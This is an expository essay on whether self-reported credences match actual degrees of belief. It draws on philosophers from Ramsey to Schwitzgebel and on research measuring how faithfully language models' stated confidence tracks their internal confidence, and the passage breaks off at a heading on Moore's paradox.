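# Whether self-reported credences reflect the beliefs an agent actually has, in people and in language models

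## Credence, report and the ways they can come apart

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition. Philosophers usually represent it by a number from 0 to 1, where 1 is the greatest confidence that the proposition is true and 0 is the greatest confidence that it is false. In *The relationship between belief and credence*, Jackson (2020) gives her own credences as about 0.9999 that 1 + 1 = 2 and about 0.9 that tomorrow will be sunny. A stated credence is the probability or level of confidence that an agent gives when asked. A friend asked how likely she is to arrive by eight may say "80%", and chatbots built on language models answer such questions in the same way. A stated credence may not match the agent's actual credence, if the agent has one.

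### Belief, and what "I think" leaves open

In everyday talk, people usually describe beliefs without numbers. A person believes that Vienna is the capital of Austria, disbelieves it, or has no view. Philosophers call the attitude of simply believing something "full" or "outright" belief.

It would be convenient if full belief were just credence above some line, say 0.95. Jackson lists this threshold view among several live ones, along with the complaint that any particular line looks arbitrary. Williamson (2020), in *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief*, has a case that tells against the line wherever it goes short of 1. Lottie holds a ticket in a fair lottery of 10,000 tickets and knows that only one will win. She puts the chance that hers will lose at 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she cautiously declines to form the belief that it will lose. Then it wins. Had she believed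 that it would lose, she would have been wrong about something, and Williamson's point is that she was wrong about nothing. So she had the very high credence without the full belief. (A defender of the threshold could dig in and insist that Lottie did hold a false belief, and a reasonable one. That seems a strange thing to tell someone who took such care not to form it.)

On Williamson's account, Lottie lacks a disposition to rely on the proposition, to use it as a premise when she works out what to do. Weatherson (2024) illustrates the difference with an example in *Belief*. Sully, a Boston Red Sox fan, gets a free choice between two bets. One pays $50 if the Red Sox win this year's World Series, and the other pays $60 if the team that won in 2004 wins this year's. Sully takes it for granted that the Red Sox won in 2004, sees that the $60 bet cannot do worse, and takes it. His friend Mack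 wonders whether they really won in 2005, decides that 2004 is very likely, and takes the same bet. Nobody could tell from the choice alone that Sully reasoned from the fact that the Red Sox won in 2004 and Mack only from its probability.

People can also say "I think" about something they consider unlikely. In Weatherson's example, a panellist on a television show about the coming football season is asked who will win the Champions League and answers, "I think Tranmere will win." Her answer is appropriate as long as she considers Tranmere more likely to win than any other single team. With *n* teams in the competition, her credence only has to be slightly above 1/*n*, so with 20 teams it could be barely more than 5%.

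Holguín (2022), in *Thinking, Guessing, and Believing*, illustrates the same effect with lottery tickets. Suppose A holds 48 tickets out of 100 and 52 other people hold one each. It is reasonable to say "I think A will win", at a credence of 0.48. It is also reasonable to say this if A holds 99 tickets, but Holguín adds that "I don't know" is reasonable then too. The same sentence therefore suits a credence of 0.48 and one of 0.99, and a speaker at 0.99 may decline to use it. Holguín argues that pressure to name somebody can't by itself explain why people name A, because "Who are you *sure* will win?" creates just as much pressure, and the natural answer to that question is "No one".

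Philosophers disagree about what this shows about belief. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, argue that the everyday notion of belief is weak. Williamson replies that in many contexts people use "believe" for something much more categorical, as when a preacher tells his congregation what they have got to believe. *Strong belief is ordinary* adds that English has other everyday expressions for attributing belief that fail the tests of weakness "think" and "believe" are supposed to pass. Settling this dispute would do little to reveal a speaker's credence, because on either view the sentence about Tranmere doesn't include a number, and someone would have to ask the speaker for one.

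### Faithful, calibrated, coherent

A stated credence is faithful when it matches the credence the speaker has, even if that credence is inaccurate. Calibration is about whether credences match how often events occur. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, the events to which he assigns a 30% probability occur 30% of the time in the long run. Unlike faithfulness, which a single statement can have or lack, calibration only makes sense for a batch of statements.

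Hilde and Joan are hypothetical weather forecasters. Hilde announces a 90% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains on 90 of them. But in her own decisions she acts as if the chance were 70%, and will pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains. Perhaps she reads out a colleague's figures and privately thinks they are too high. Joan announces a 70% chance on each of 100 days and will also pay at most 70 cents for the ticket, but it rains on only 50 of those days.

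| | States | Acts on | Rain falls on | Statement minus credence | Statement minus frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hilde | 90% | 70% | 90% of days | 20 points | 0 |
| Joan | 70% | 70% | 50% of days | 0 | 20 points |

Hilde's forecasts are calibrated, though they don't match what she believes. A listener deciding whether to take an umbrella should follow her rather than Joan, who reports her beliefs faithfully but is miscalibrated. A psychologist who tried to learn what the two women believe from their track records alone would wrongly conclude that Hilde reports her beliefs and Joan does not.

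The example simplifies by inferring credences directly from bets. *Formal Representations of Belief*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that a bet measures a credence but is not the same thing, and that the measurement can fail. Someone who dreads a party's victory may pay $20 for a ticket that returns $100 if the party wins, even though they think a win very unlikely, because the money would be some comfort. Similarly, Hilde might have a credence of 0.9 and dislike gambling, in which case her announcements matched her credence. How closely behavior determines a credence depends on what a credence is, and theories differ on that.

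A forecaster can also be well calibrated while knowing very little. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

Finally, a set of credences is coherent if it satisfies the three axioms of probability: no proposition has a probability below 0, the proposition that covers every possibility has probability 1, and when two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their separate probabilities. A person with credence 0.7 in rain and 0.4 in no rain violates these axioms, since the two should add up to 1. The traditional argument that she has made a mistake is based on betting. If she pays 70 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains, and 40 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if it doesn't, she spends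 $1.10 and gets back $1 whether or not it rains.

Actual people break the axioms of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the theory as an account of how they ought to think. This matters for anyone who tests reports by checking whether they are coherent. If a person's credences are incoherent, a faithful report of them will be incoherent too, and coherent numbers would be a reason for suspicion. Coherence doesn't guarantee calibration either. Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster who updates on evidence in the standard way expects to be well calibrated, but her forecasts may still be badly calibrated.

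### Four ways a stated credence can mislead

Hilde's case leaves open why her announcements differ from her credence. A reported number can fail to match a person's credence for several different reasons, and a remedy for one may not help with another. For example, a builder might tell a client that she is 90% sure she will finish the roof by June.

A person may be insincere. She may know that her credence is 60% but report a different number because she wants a job. Experimenters try to remove this sort of motive with proper scoring rules, which set payments so that a person expects to earn the most by stating her true credence.

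She may also be sincere but wrong about her own credence. She says 90%, yet she has hired the scaffolding until the end of August and told her next client not to expect her before September. If arrangements like these reflect what she expects, her credence in a June finish is well below 0.9 and she hasn't noticed. Paying her to be honest wouldn't make her report more accurate, because she is already being as honest as she can.

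Sometimes people know how confident they are but choose the wrong number to express it. A builder might know that she is fairly confident of finishing a roof on time, and say 90% because that is what "fairly confident" sounds like to her. If asked how many of ten such roofs she would expect to finish on time, she says seven. The second question gets a more accurate answer, although neither her belief nor how well she knows it has changed. This kind of error is hard to separate sharply from self-ignorance, because a person who can't tell whether her confidence is nearer to seven in ten or nine in ten arguably doesn't quite know her own state.

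The builder may also have had no definite credence to report. Perhaps the builder had never considered the date until the client asked, and gave a figure because the question called for one. Williamson raises this worry about bets too. If an experimenter offers someone a long series of odd wagers and computes credences from her choices, the procedure may have created those credences instead of revealing them. He says one would at least want evidence that the results don't depend much on the order of the bets.

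He also doubts that people could do much of their reasoning in credences. Anyone can conclude "B" from "A or B" and "not A". But if each premise has a probability of 80%, the probability of B could be anything from 60% to 80%, so the premises' probabilities alone don't determine the conclusion's. The philosopher Richard Holton goes further in a passage that Jackson quotes, holding that people "cannot form credences at all". Jackson points out that Holton still allows for "partial beliefs" that come in degrees, and that almost nobody denies that people are surer of some things than of others. The open question is whether that sureness is fine-grained enough for a number to describe it accurately or inaccurately.

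A middle position holds that the agent's belief state is real but can't be described by a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a modern euro that extensive testing has shown to be fair with an irregular, weathered coin from an archaeological dig. Someone who has to give a probability of heads might well say "50%" for both. For the euro, that is what she believes. For the old coin she has almost no evidence, and defenders of imprecise credences would represent her attitude by a set of probabilities, which might run from 0 to 1. On their view, her "50%" for the old coin reports a single value that her attitude doesn't have, even though she has neither lied nor misread herself.

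### What it means for a language model to "say 80%"

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, runs the network again, and repeats until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw lands on less probable tokens. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights over an enormous quantity of text so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using sample answers, people's preferences between answers, or reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more probable.

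"The model says 80%" therefore means that the text drawn from the model contains "80%" as its answer. That number is easy to confuse with other probabilities, which need not match it or one another. Suppose the prompt asks how likely rain is in Lisbon tomorrow, and that at the place where the number goes, the token "80" has a probability of 0.35 and "70" has 0.30. The 0.35 is the chance of drawing that token, not a probability of rain, and another run may well produce "70%". If the prompt asks for a yes or a no, the token "Yes" might have a probability of 0.6. If the model generates some reasoning before each answer, and an experimenter draws twenty answers, seventeen might be "yes".

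A track record only compares reported credences with what happened. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) asked a model trained for forecasting 296 questions, ten times each at ten temperature settings, and found it overconfident across those settings. Joan is also overconfident, but her reports match her beliefs, and a track record cannot show whether the model's reports do too.

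To score faithfulness, researchers need a proxy for the model's own confidence. In *MetaFaith*, Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025) draw 20 extra answers to the same question and use how strongly they support an assertion as the model's intrinsic confidence in it. Another model rates how decisively the original answer words that assertion. The faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and confidence, so with numbers in place of wording, Hilde would score 1 − |0.9 − 0.7| = 0.8 and Joan would score 1. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) reports that the score is 0.5 when decisiveness is unrelated to confidence.

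Across 16 models, Liu and colleagues found that the wording of answers mostly did not track this measure, and that methods designed to improve calibration could make faithfulness worse. Calibration and faithfulness can therefore diverge in real systems as well as in hypothetical forecasters. The finding bears on credence only to the extent that the measure is a good stand-in for it. A model that gives the same answer twenty times out of twenty counts as fully confident, whatever the reason for the repetition. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes its own figure for internal confidence as a proxy that depends on the estimator.

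*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model's internal activations contain information about whether its answer is correct, but that the process generating its stated confidence fails to use it. A method that reads this signal and steers the stated confidence towards it improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This is good evidence that the information was available, but weaker evidence that the model had a credence its stated number failed to express. A signal can track the truth without being a degree of belief, just as a barometer reading can track the weather without being a belief about it.

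## What makes it true that an agent has a given credence

Hilde says there is a 90% chance of rain but will pay only 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Anyone who claims she misreported her credence must identify some fact about her, other than what she said, that makes her credence 0.7 rather than 0.9. The obvious candidate is the price she will pay. Other candidates are how sure she feels, her preferences as a whole, or the interpretation that makes the best sense of her overall. These can imply different credences for the same person, so a report that is wrong on one theory of credence may be right on another.

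### Ramsey on feeling and action

In his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey rejected the view that the degree of a belief is the intensity of a feeling of conviction. On that view, people could report their credences by noticing how strong the feeling was. Ramsey objected that the beliefs people hold most firmly often come with hardly any feeling. Someone crossing her kitchen is completely sure that the floor will hold, but feels nothing about it.

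Frank Ramsey proposed that the degree of a belief is a causal property of it, roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". In his example, a traveler at a crossroads thinks she knows the right road but isn't certain, and she could walk across the fields to ask somebody. The less sure she is, the further she will walk to ask. Suppose she would lose an hour by taking the wrong road, and would go at most 15 minutes out of her way to ask. If *p* is her credence that she has the right road, carrying on without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*) × 60 minutes. When she is indifferent between asking and carrying on, that loss equals 15 minutes, so *p* is 0.75.

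Ramsey thought people make bets of this sort all their lives. Using bets for money to measure credence makes the arithmetic easier, but he called the method "fundamentally sound" but inexact, partly because an extra dollar matters less to a person who already has plenty, and partly because some people enjoy betting and others hate it (quoted in Rabinowicz and Eriksson 2014, *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*).

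To deal with the first problem, Ramsey needed a scale of how much a person values things (now called utility) that didn't presuppose her credences. Suppose Ana considers a ticket that pays $1,000 if it rains to be worth exactly $580. Dividing $580 by $1,000 gives 0.58, which is her credence only if each dollar matters to her as much as the last. Ramsey's method avoids this assumption by starting with a proposition that she doesn't care about for its own sake and believes to degree one half. A coin landing heads will do, provided she doesn't mind which side wins her the better of two prizes. If a toss for $1,000 or nothing is worth $300 to her, then $300 is halfway between nothing and $1,000 on her scale. If a toss for $1,000 or $300 is worth $580 to her, then $580 is three quarters of the way up. The rain ticket is also worth $580, so her credence in rain is 0.75.

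Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, writes the general rule as a formula. If β is a ticket that pays $1 if *p* is true and nothing otherwise, and U is the person's utility, then

P(*p*) = (U(β) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

Elliott thinks this gets something right about how belief and preference are connected, and that nearly every formal theory of decision keeps some version of it. He doesn't offer it as a definition of credence, and thinks there are compelling counterexamples to defining credence that way.

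Ramsey soon moved away from the psychological side of his proposal. His 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* treats subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximize expected utility (the average utility of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities).

### Credence as a betting rate

Commentators commonly read the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti as going further than Ramsey and defining credences by bets. As this view is usually stated, a bet on a proposition has a price *C* and a stake *S*, the prize if the proposition is true. The bet is fair for an agent if she would be willing either to buy it or to sell it at that price. Her credence is the ratio *C*/*S* in her fair bets, and having that credence is nothing more than being willing to bet in this way. For example, someone has a credence of 0.8 in rain if 80 cents is her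 fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains.

Defining a person's credences by her bets makes them public and easy to measure. It also oddly implies that someone who refuses all bets on principle has no credences, even if she is packing a raincoat because she expects rain. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that by an "operational definition" de Finetti meant a procedure for measuring opinions that exist before anyone bets. De Finetti worried, for instance, that a bettor facing a bookmaker might have reasons to hide her real probabilities, which she could not do if her bets defined them.

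If bets define credences, Hilde's 90% is wrong. If bets only measure credences, they could also be wrong. Rabinowicz and Eriksson point out that the offer of a bet can change what a person expects, so bets can mismeasure credences even when the person has no odd attitudes to money.

In one of their cases, Nora is 90% confident that she will be asleep by midnight. She also knows that if she had money riding on it, she would lie there trying to fall asleep, and she puts her chances in that case at 50%. So she will pay at most 50 cents for a ticket that returns $1 if she is asleep by midnight. An observer who infers her credence from that price gets 0.5, but her credence before the offer was 0.9. If she had told a friend "90%" before the offer, the observer would conclude that she had overstated her confidence by 40 points, even though her report was accurate.

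Rabinowicz and Eriksson give a condition for when a bet on a proposition *A* is acceptable. Its price-to-stake ratio must not exceed

P(bet on *A* □→ *A* | opportunity to bet on *A*),

which is the agent's credence that *A* would be true if she made the bet, on the supposition that she has the chance to make it. This only reduces to her plain credence in *A* if she thinks that betting wouldn't affect whether *A* is true, and that having the chance to bet tells her nothing about it.

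The second condition can fail for any proposition. Suppose Nora has a credence of 0.6 that a certain horse will win. If a stranger offers to sell her a ticket that pays $1 if the horse wins, she suspects he knows something bad about the horse, and her credence falls to 0.5. If he asks to buy such a ticket from her, she suspects he knows something good, and her credence rises to 0.7. She will therefore buy only at 50 cents or less and sell only at 70 cents or more. No price is fair under the definition, so the definition gives her no credence.

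One reply, which Rabinowicz and Eriksson attribute to Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb, is that such bets still match the credence Nora has once she has heard the offer. That's true, but the offer was meant to reveal the credence she had before. Another reply compares her to an electrical wire with a circuit breaker that opens whenever a conductor touches the wire. The wire is disposed to conduct, but touching it removes the disposition. Perhaps Nora is likewise disposed to bet at 60 cents, but loses that disposition when somebody offers her the bet. Rabinowicz and Eriksson find this attractive, but they doubt that a disposition exists if the conditions for showing it normally interfere with it.

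An experimenter can reduce the problem, for example by letting people see that a die sets the price and decides whether they buy or sell. Nora would then have no reason to suspect inside knowledge about the horse. This makes betting a better measure of credence, but it can't fix the definition. As Rabinowicz and Eriksson say of more elaborate repairs, people need some independent understanding of credence to know which hypothetical bets would be the right ones.

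### What representation theorems show

Perhaps single bets are too fragile a basis for a person's credences, and her credences depend on all her preferences together. This view draws on representation theorems, the best known of which was published by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Savage considers an agent's preferences among options whose results depend on facts she is unsure of, and he assumes that these preferences follow certain rules. She can compare any two options. If she prefers the first to the second and the second to a third, she prefers the first to the third. If two options have the same result when it rains, that shared result doesn't affect her choice between them. Savage also assumes further conditions, including one that guarantees enough options to make fine comparisons.

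Under these assumptions, by the theorem, exactly one probability function can be combined with a suitable utility function to represent her as always preferring the option with the higher expected utility. The utility function is also unique, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit.

An agent's preferences can determine a numerical range for her credence without her reporting a probability. Suppose she treats the 100 tickets in a lottery as interchangeable. She would rather receive a prize if it rains than if the winning ticket is among the first 63, but she would rather receive it if the winning ticket is among the first 65 than if it rains. Her probability for rain must then be between 0.63 and 0.65, and a lottery with more tickets would narrow this range further.

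But Jackson, in *The Cognitive Science of Credence*, notes that real people have preferences that don't satisfy the conditions the theorems require. Preferences can also fail to reflect credences. In an example she takes from Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg, many people know that cockroaches are harmless but would still rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. Inferring their credences from that behavior would wrongly suggest that they think the cockroach is dangerous.

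Even if an agent's preferences follow every rule, the theorem shows only that she can be represented as having probabilistic credences and maximizing expected utility. It doesn't show that she has those credences. In *What are degrees of belief?*, Eriksson and Hajek (2007) raise this among other objections to attempts to derive credence from preference. Other representations fit her choices equally well. Lyle Zynda pointed out that one can replace each probability *p* with 9*p* + 1, so that a credence of 0.6 becomes 6.4, and change the rule for evaluating options so that she still makes the same choices. The new numbers aren't probabilities, since they run from 1 to 10 and don't add up in the right way. Something besides her choices has to make the probabilistic description true of her and the alternative false.

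A defender can answer that this is only a change of units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so the two descriptions agree about the agent and differ only in how they write down her credences. That seems right for Zynda's numbers, but it doesn't help with the cockroach, where the choices indicate the wrong belief on any scale. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, conclude that the theorems can't establish what degrees of belief are. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise finds no indication in them that the constructed probabilities must correspond to a person's degrees of belief.

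### Lewis and the interpretation of Karl

David Lewis used a wider range of facts. His *Radical Interpretation* (1974) imagines someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, but nothing yet about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis was asking how the physical facts about Karl determine these things, not how a real investigator might discover them. His answer, which philosophers call interpretationism, is that Karl has whatever beliefs and desires best fit a set of commonsense principles about people.

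Under the Rationalization Principle, the beliefs and desires the interpreter assigns to Karl should give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis spells this out as maximizing expected utility. Under the Principle of Charity, the interpreter should assign Karl the beliefs he ought to have given the life he has had. If his evidence was misleading, these include the errors she would have made in his place.

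Charity is necessary because behavior fits too many combinations of belief and desire. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends Lewis's claim that even a perfectly rational agent's evidence and choices leave her beliefs and desires radically underdetermined. Elliott attributes the apparent conflict between this claim and theorems that promise a single probability function to how the theorems describe choices. A theorem might start from a preference for "a prize if it rains", whereas Lewis starts from raw behavior, such as a hand reaching for a slip of paper. To describe the reaching as a choice of a prize if it rains, we must already know what the person believes about the slip.

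Lewis adds a Manifestation Principle, which applies directly to reports. According to this principle, a person's beliefs should normally show in what they are disposed to say, unless they have a special reason for deception or secrecy. These dispositions are therefore among the facts that determine what the person believes.

Suppose Hilde's charts and instruments strongly support a 90% chance of rain, and she has no reason to deceive anybody. Charity and Manifestation both favor a credence of 0.9. Her refusal to pay more than 70 cents for the ticket favors 0.7, but a credence of 0.9 together with a dislike of gambling explains it just as well. If the ticket is the only evidence against 0.9, then 0.9 is the better interpretation. But suppose she also keeps holding garden parties that someone with her tastes would cancel if they thought rain was 90% likely. A dislike of gambling doesn't explain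 the parties, so 0.7 starts to look better.

On this view, Hilde can be wrong about her own credence, because her other behavior can outweigh what she says. But what she says also helps determine her credence, so nobody can check her report against a credence that was fixed entirely without it. If her other behavior fits 0.9 and 0.7 about equally well, her saying "90%" may be what makes it true that her credence is 0.9.

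### Eriksson and Hajek's monk, and credence as a primitive

Eriksson and Hajek reject Lewis's, de Finetti's and Ramsey's accounts because all three tie credence to preference. Their best-known counterexample is a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He believes that the mountain across the valley is Everest and not K2, but he won't bet on it at any price because he is indifferent among all things. If such a monk is conceivable, having a credence can't consist in having preferences.

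Elliott advises against replying that the monk would surely prefer not to be kicked in the shins, since a more general version of the problem survives that reply. He accepts that the monk example refutes any account that reduces a person's credences to the preferences she has at the time, but he doubts that many people ever held such an account. Other accounts can allow for the monk. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, admits that he had stated his problem too individualistically. On his later view, as Elliott explains it, whether a state is a given credence depends on the role it typically plays. If the monk is in the state that typically leads people to bet heavily on Everest, he is confident that it's Everest, whatever the state does in him.

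This seems to me the best available reply to the monk. It also means that even a complete record of one person's behavior might not settle what her credence is.

Eriksson and Hajek instead propose treating "degree of belief" as a primitive concept, one that the theory of rational belief and decision starts from and doesn't define in other terms. A primitive credence could still cause bets, plans, hesitation and sincere reports. All of these would be evidence about it, but no one kind would be decisive by definition. An investigator would look for the best explanation of both Nora's "90%" and her 50-cent limit, and could conclude that the bet was misleading.

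The view that credence is primitive has trouble explaining the numbers. Elliott argues that an account of what it is to believe something to degree 0.5 or 0.6 should help explain why the second belief is stronger and why those numbers suit them. The link to preference offers an explanation, because to someone with credence 0.6, a $1 ticket is worth six tenths of the way from nothing to $1. Someone who treats credence as primitive can use that link to measure credences, but then needs a reason to trust it over other ways of assigning numbers. Without one, they can say that Nora is fairly sure, but it's hard to say what would make "90%" more accurate than "80%". Jackson reports that Hajek no longer endorses the primitive view.

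Rabinowicz and Eriksson suggest defining beliefs by two roles, tracking the truth and guiding behavior, though they admit this needs a lot of work. Beliefs also have effects that don't depend on choice. For example, a learner who is confident before a driving test may drive better because she is calm. On this approach, an investigator could treat what a person has learned, what she chooses and how calmly she behaves as evidence of her credence, without expecting any of them to match it exactly.

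### If the state is vague

All these theories are easier to state if each credence is a single number. Jackson thinks some are, such as a credence in the result of a coin toss, but says that even after careful thought she wouldn't form a credence of 0.648 that her neighbor has a can of tuna in the pantry. Terence Horgan, like Holton, denies that people have any precise credences. Jackson says the existence of credences is uncontroversial in both philosophy and psychology if the term is used more broadly to cover any level of confidence.

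The psychological evidence she reviews is more about how people use their confidence than whether they have any. Samuel Johnson and colleagues argued in 2020 that people clearly have probabilistic attitudes, but that when they make further predictions they tend to treat uncertain information as true or false and ignore small probabilities. Someone who thinks a friend will probably come by train may plan the whole evening around the timetable, without allowing for the chance that the friend will drive. Those plans suggest certainty, but if asked how confident they were, the person might sincerely say "80%".

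Holton draws on a different finding. People answer questions about medical tests more accurately when they are given frequencies (10 in every 1,000 women have breast cancer, and 8 of those 10 test positive) than when they are given the same facts as probabilities (1% and 80%). If people reasoned by combining credences, he argues, the probabilities would give them exactly what they needed. The finding is stronger evidence that people are poor at calculating with probabilities than that they lack credences, since a person could have a definite degree of confidence and still be bad at combining it with others.

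Jackson suggests asking people what they believe, then how confident they are, and finally whether they already had that level of confidence or formed it in response to the question. The last answer would be worth knowing, though it would also be a self-report. She also points out that if people decline to give a number, it may be hard to tell whether they have no credence or one that is hard to introspect.

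Betting doesn't easily settle whether a credence is precise either. Suppose Nora's attitude to the horse is vague and best represented by a set of probabilities from 0.5 to 0.7. On one common approach, she will buy a $1 ticket at 50 cents or less, sell at 70 cents or more, and do neither in between. She gave the same prices when her credence was exactly 0.6 and she suspected the stranger of inside knowledge. An observer would have to rule out that suspicion before treating the gap between her prices as a sign of vagueness.

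If Nora's attitude really is vague, "60%" can still be a reasonable answer. She may mean something like "about 60%", or she may be picking one value from the range because someone asked for a number. "55%" would have been just as good, though "90%" would still be wrong. Saying "60%" on Monday and "55%" on Tuesday wouldn't show that she had changed her mind or misread herself. Lewis allows that the facts may leave some of Karl's beliefs indeterminate, so on his view there may be no further fact about Nora that would make 60% correct and 55% incorrect.

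How much we can learn from a check therefore depends on how wide the range is. A five-point difference between Nora's stated credence and her betting price is not evidence of a misreport if her attitude spans twenty points. If her range for the weathered coin ran from 0 to 1, no number she gave for heads could fall outside it.

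## Occurrent belief, avowal and Moore's paradox

Suppose a builder says she is 90% sure of finishing a roof by June, but she has hired scaffolding until the end of August. When the client asks, she thinks through the job, counts the weeks, and June really does strike her as very likely. Her answer expresses what she thinks at that moment, although her arrangements fit a much lower number. Whether she has misreported her credence depends on whether "credence" means her judgment when asked or the confidence her arrangements reflect.

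An occurrent belief is one that a person is consciously thinking of now. A dispositional belief consists in how she tends to act, reason and react, whether or not she is thinking about the matter. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (Schwitzgebel, 2010) borrows an example from Gilbert Ryle. Someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin will say so and object when others deny it, but she will also skate warily and shudder at the thought of falling in. She has these tendencies even when she isn't thinking about the ice.

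Philosophers often call an occurrent belief a judgment. Silins, in *Judgment as a Guide to Belief*, uses "belief" only for the standing state. He notes that standing beliefs often cause judgments, which is a reason to think the two are different.

An avowal is a sincere first-person statement that expresses a belief and that the speaker doesn't infer from evidence about herself. *Precis of Authority and Estrangement* (Moran, 2004) defines it by how the speaker arrives at her answer. For example, she settles whether she believes it will rain by considering whether it will rain. If a builder instead looks at her scaffolding contract and concludes, "Apparently I expect to finish late", she reports a belief without avowing it. Her report may still predict what she does next better than an avowal would.

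A sincere avowal seems to guarantee an occurrent judgment. If the builder answers by thinking about the roof and means what she says, she judges a June finish likely as she speaks. It is hard to see what else her sincerity could be. But her dispositions cover many situations that she isn't in and isn't thinking about, and one sincere thought can't guarantee that she has all of those dispositions.

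### People who can't avow what they believe, or don't act on what they avow

Moran examines cases in which people can't answer a question about their beliefs just by considering the world. In one, a patient in psychoanalysis feels betrayed by a dead parent. She and her analyst infer this from evidence about her, and she becomes convinced of it. Yet when she considers whether her parent did betray her, she answers no or can't settle the question, so she can report the belief but not avow it.

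What she can avow is only one piece of evidence about what she believes. We would need a further reason to let it outweigh all the other evidence and conclude that she doesn't have the belief in that case.

In Schwitzgebel's cases, by contrast, people sincerely judge one thing but act or react as if they believed another. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet on the first day of class the black students never look bright to her. A good essay from one of them surprises her more than it should, and her bias affects her grading. Kaipeng accepts the Stoic arguments that death is not bad, but trembles on the battlefield, and not only because he expects pain. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work will be closed for a month, but still drives toward it the next morning and the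 morning after.

Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that these people believe what they profess or that they don't. He compares them to his computer, which is stable except when he has recently printed something. There is no good one-word answer to whether the computer is stable, but he should probably say "no" to a friend who wants to print her dissertation on it.

Other philosophers give firmer answers. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler hold that Juliet believes what she judges. Gendler argues that beliefs respond to evidence, and she uses "alief" for automatic reactions that don't. Schwitzgebel replies that automatic reactions often do respond to evidence. When he starts parking in a new lot, he soon walks the right way out of his office without thinking. He adds that Juliet's considered judgment is tied to her politics, so it might change slowly if the evidence turned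 against it. David Hunter's view implies that Juliet believes what her conduct suggests and not what she says, while Brie Gertler's seems to imply that she believes both.

In *How Might Degrees of Belief Shift?*, Darrell Rowbottom suggests that Juliet's credence in racial equality might be high in a debate and fall when she faces a class. Schwitzgebel had objected that this leaves no answer to what she believes while mowing the lawn. He added that she could undervalue a black student's essay on racial equality and agree with its conclusion at the same time. Rowbottom answers that the credence need only shift when something specific triggers it, so the lawn case is no problem. As for the essay, Juliet may be wrong about her own credence, and feel convinced when it is low enough to explain the grade. He also says that very fast shifts would be hard to rule out, but they would be equally hard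 to confirm. His account seems most natural for Ben, who simply forgets, and Schwitzgebel admits that it is tempting there.

Schwitzgebel has the more general worry that a single degree of belief often describes an agent's dispositions badly, because they can diverge in many ways. Suppose Juliet's arguments fit a credence of 0.98 in racial equality and her grading fits 0.4. An average of about 0.7 would lead us to expect somebody who hedges in debate, which Juliet never does. No number would describe her attitude well unless it came with a description of the circumstances. Her case differs from Nora's, whose attitude to the horse is vague enough that any number between 0.5 and 0.7 would describe it.

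Schwitzgebel grants that his dispute with Gendler and Zimmerman is partly about how to use the word "belief". *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief* defends his usage by arguing that it directs attention to people's overall ways of acting and reacting. This argument supports using the word his way but doesn't tell us anything new about Juliet. Everyone in the dispute can agree that her avowal accurately expresses her judgment and is a poor guide to her grading.

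### What a judgment entitles a person to say

Silins accepts that someone can judge a thing without believing it. A traveler might think "My flight leaves at noon" by a slip, then realize that she doesn't believe this and never did. Even so, he argues that judging something to be true gives a person immediate but fallible justification for believing that she believes it. The justification is immediate in that it doesn't depend on her being justified in any other belief, such as the belief that she usually believes what she judges. It is fallible in that she can make the judgment without having the belief. Other evidence can also defeat the justification, such as her therapist telling her that she doesn't believe it.

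Silins and Schwitzgebel disagree less than they seem to, because Silins is asking what a person is justified in thinking she believes, while Schwitzgebel is asking what she actually believes. Before Juliet noticed her reactions to her students, she could have been justified in saying that she believed in racial equality, even if that wasn't quite right. Once she has noticed them, she has evidence against that claim about herself.

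These examples don't show how often judgments mislead, which probably varies with the subject. In another of Schwitzgebel's examples, someone hears that John has replaced Georgia as head of the department and is at once disposed to take questions to John, put forms in John's box, and look for John in the head's office. Beliefs tied to a person's values change much more slowly. A stated credence about tomorrow's weather is presumably more like the belief about John than like Juliet's egalitarianism, so there is less reason to distrust it.

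Silins uses an argument of Timothy Williamson's to show that even an attentive person can't always know whether she believes something. Belle's confidence in some proposition falls very slowly, from a level at which she believes it to one at which she doesn't, and she keeps checking whether she still believes it. If she knows at one moment that she believes it, she must still believe it at the next, since otherwise she would have been too close to error to count as knowing. So if she always knew that she believed it when she did, she would still believe it at the last moment, when by assumption she doesn't. At some point, then, she believes it without knowing that she does. This argument doesn't refute Silins's claim, because the claim is about justification, which a person can have for something false.

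### Moore's paradox

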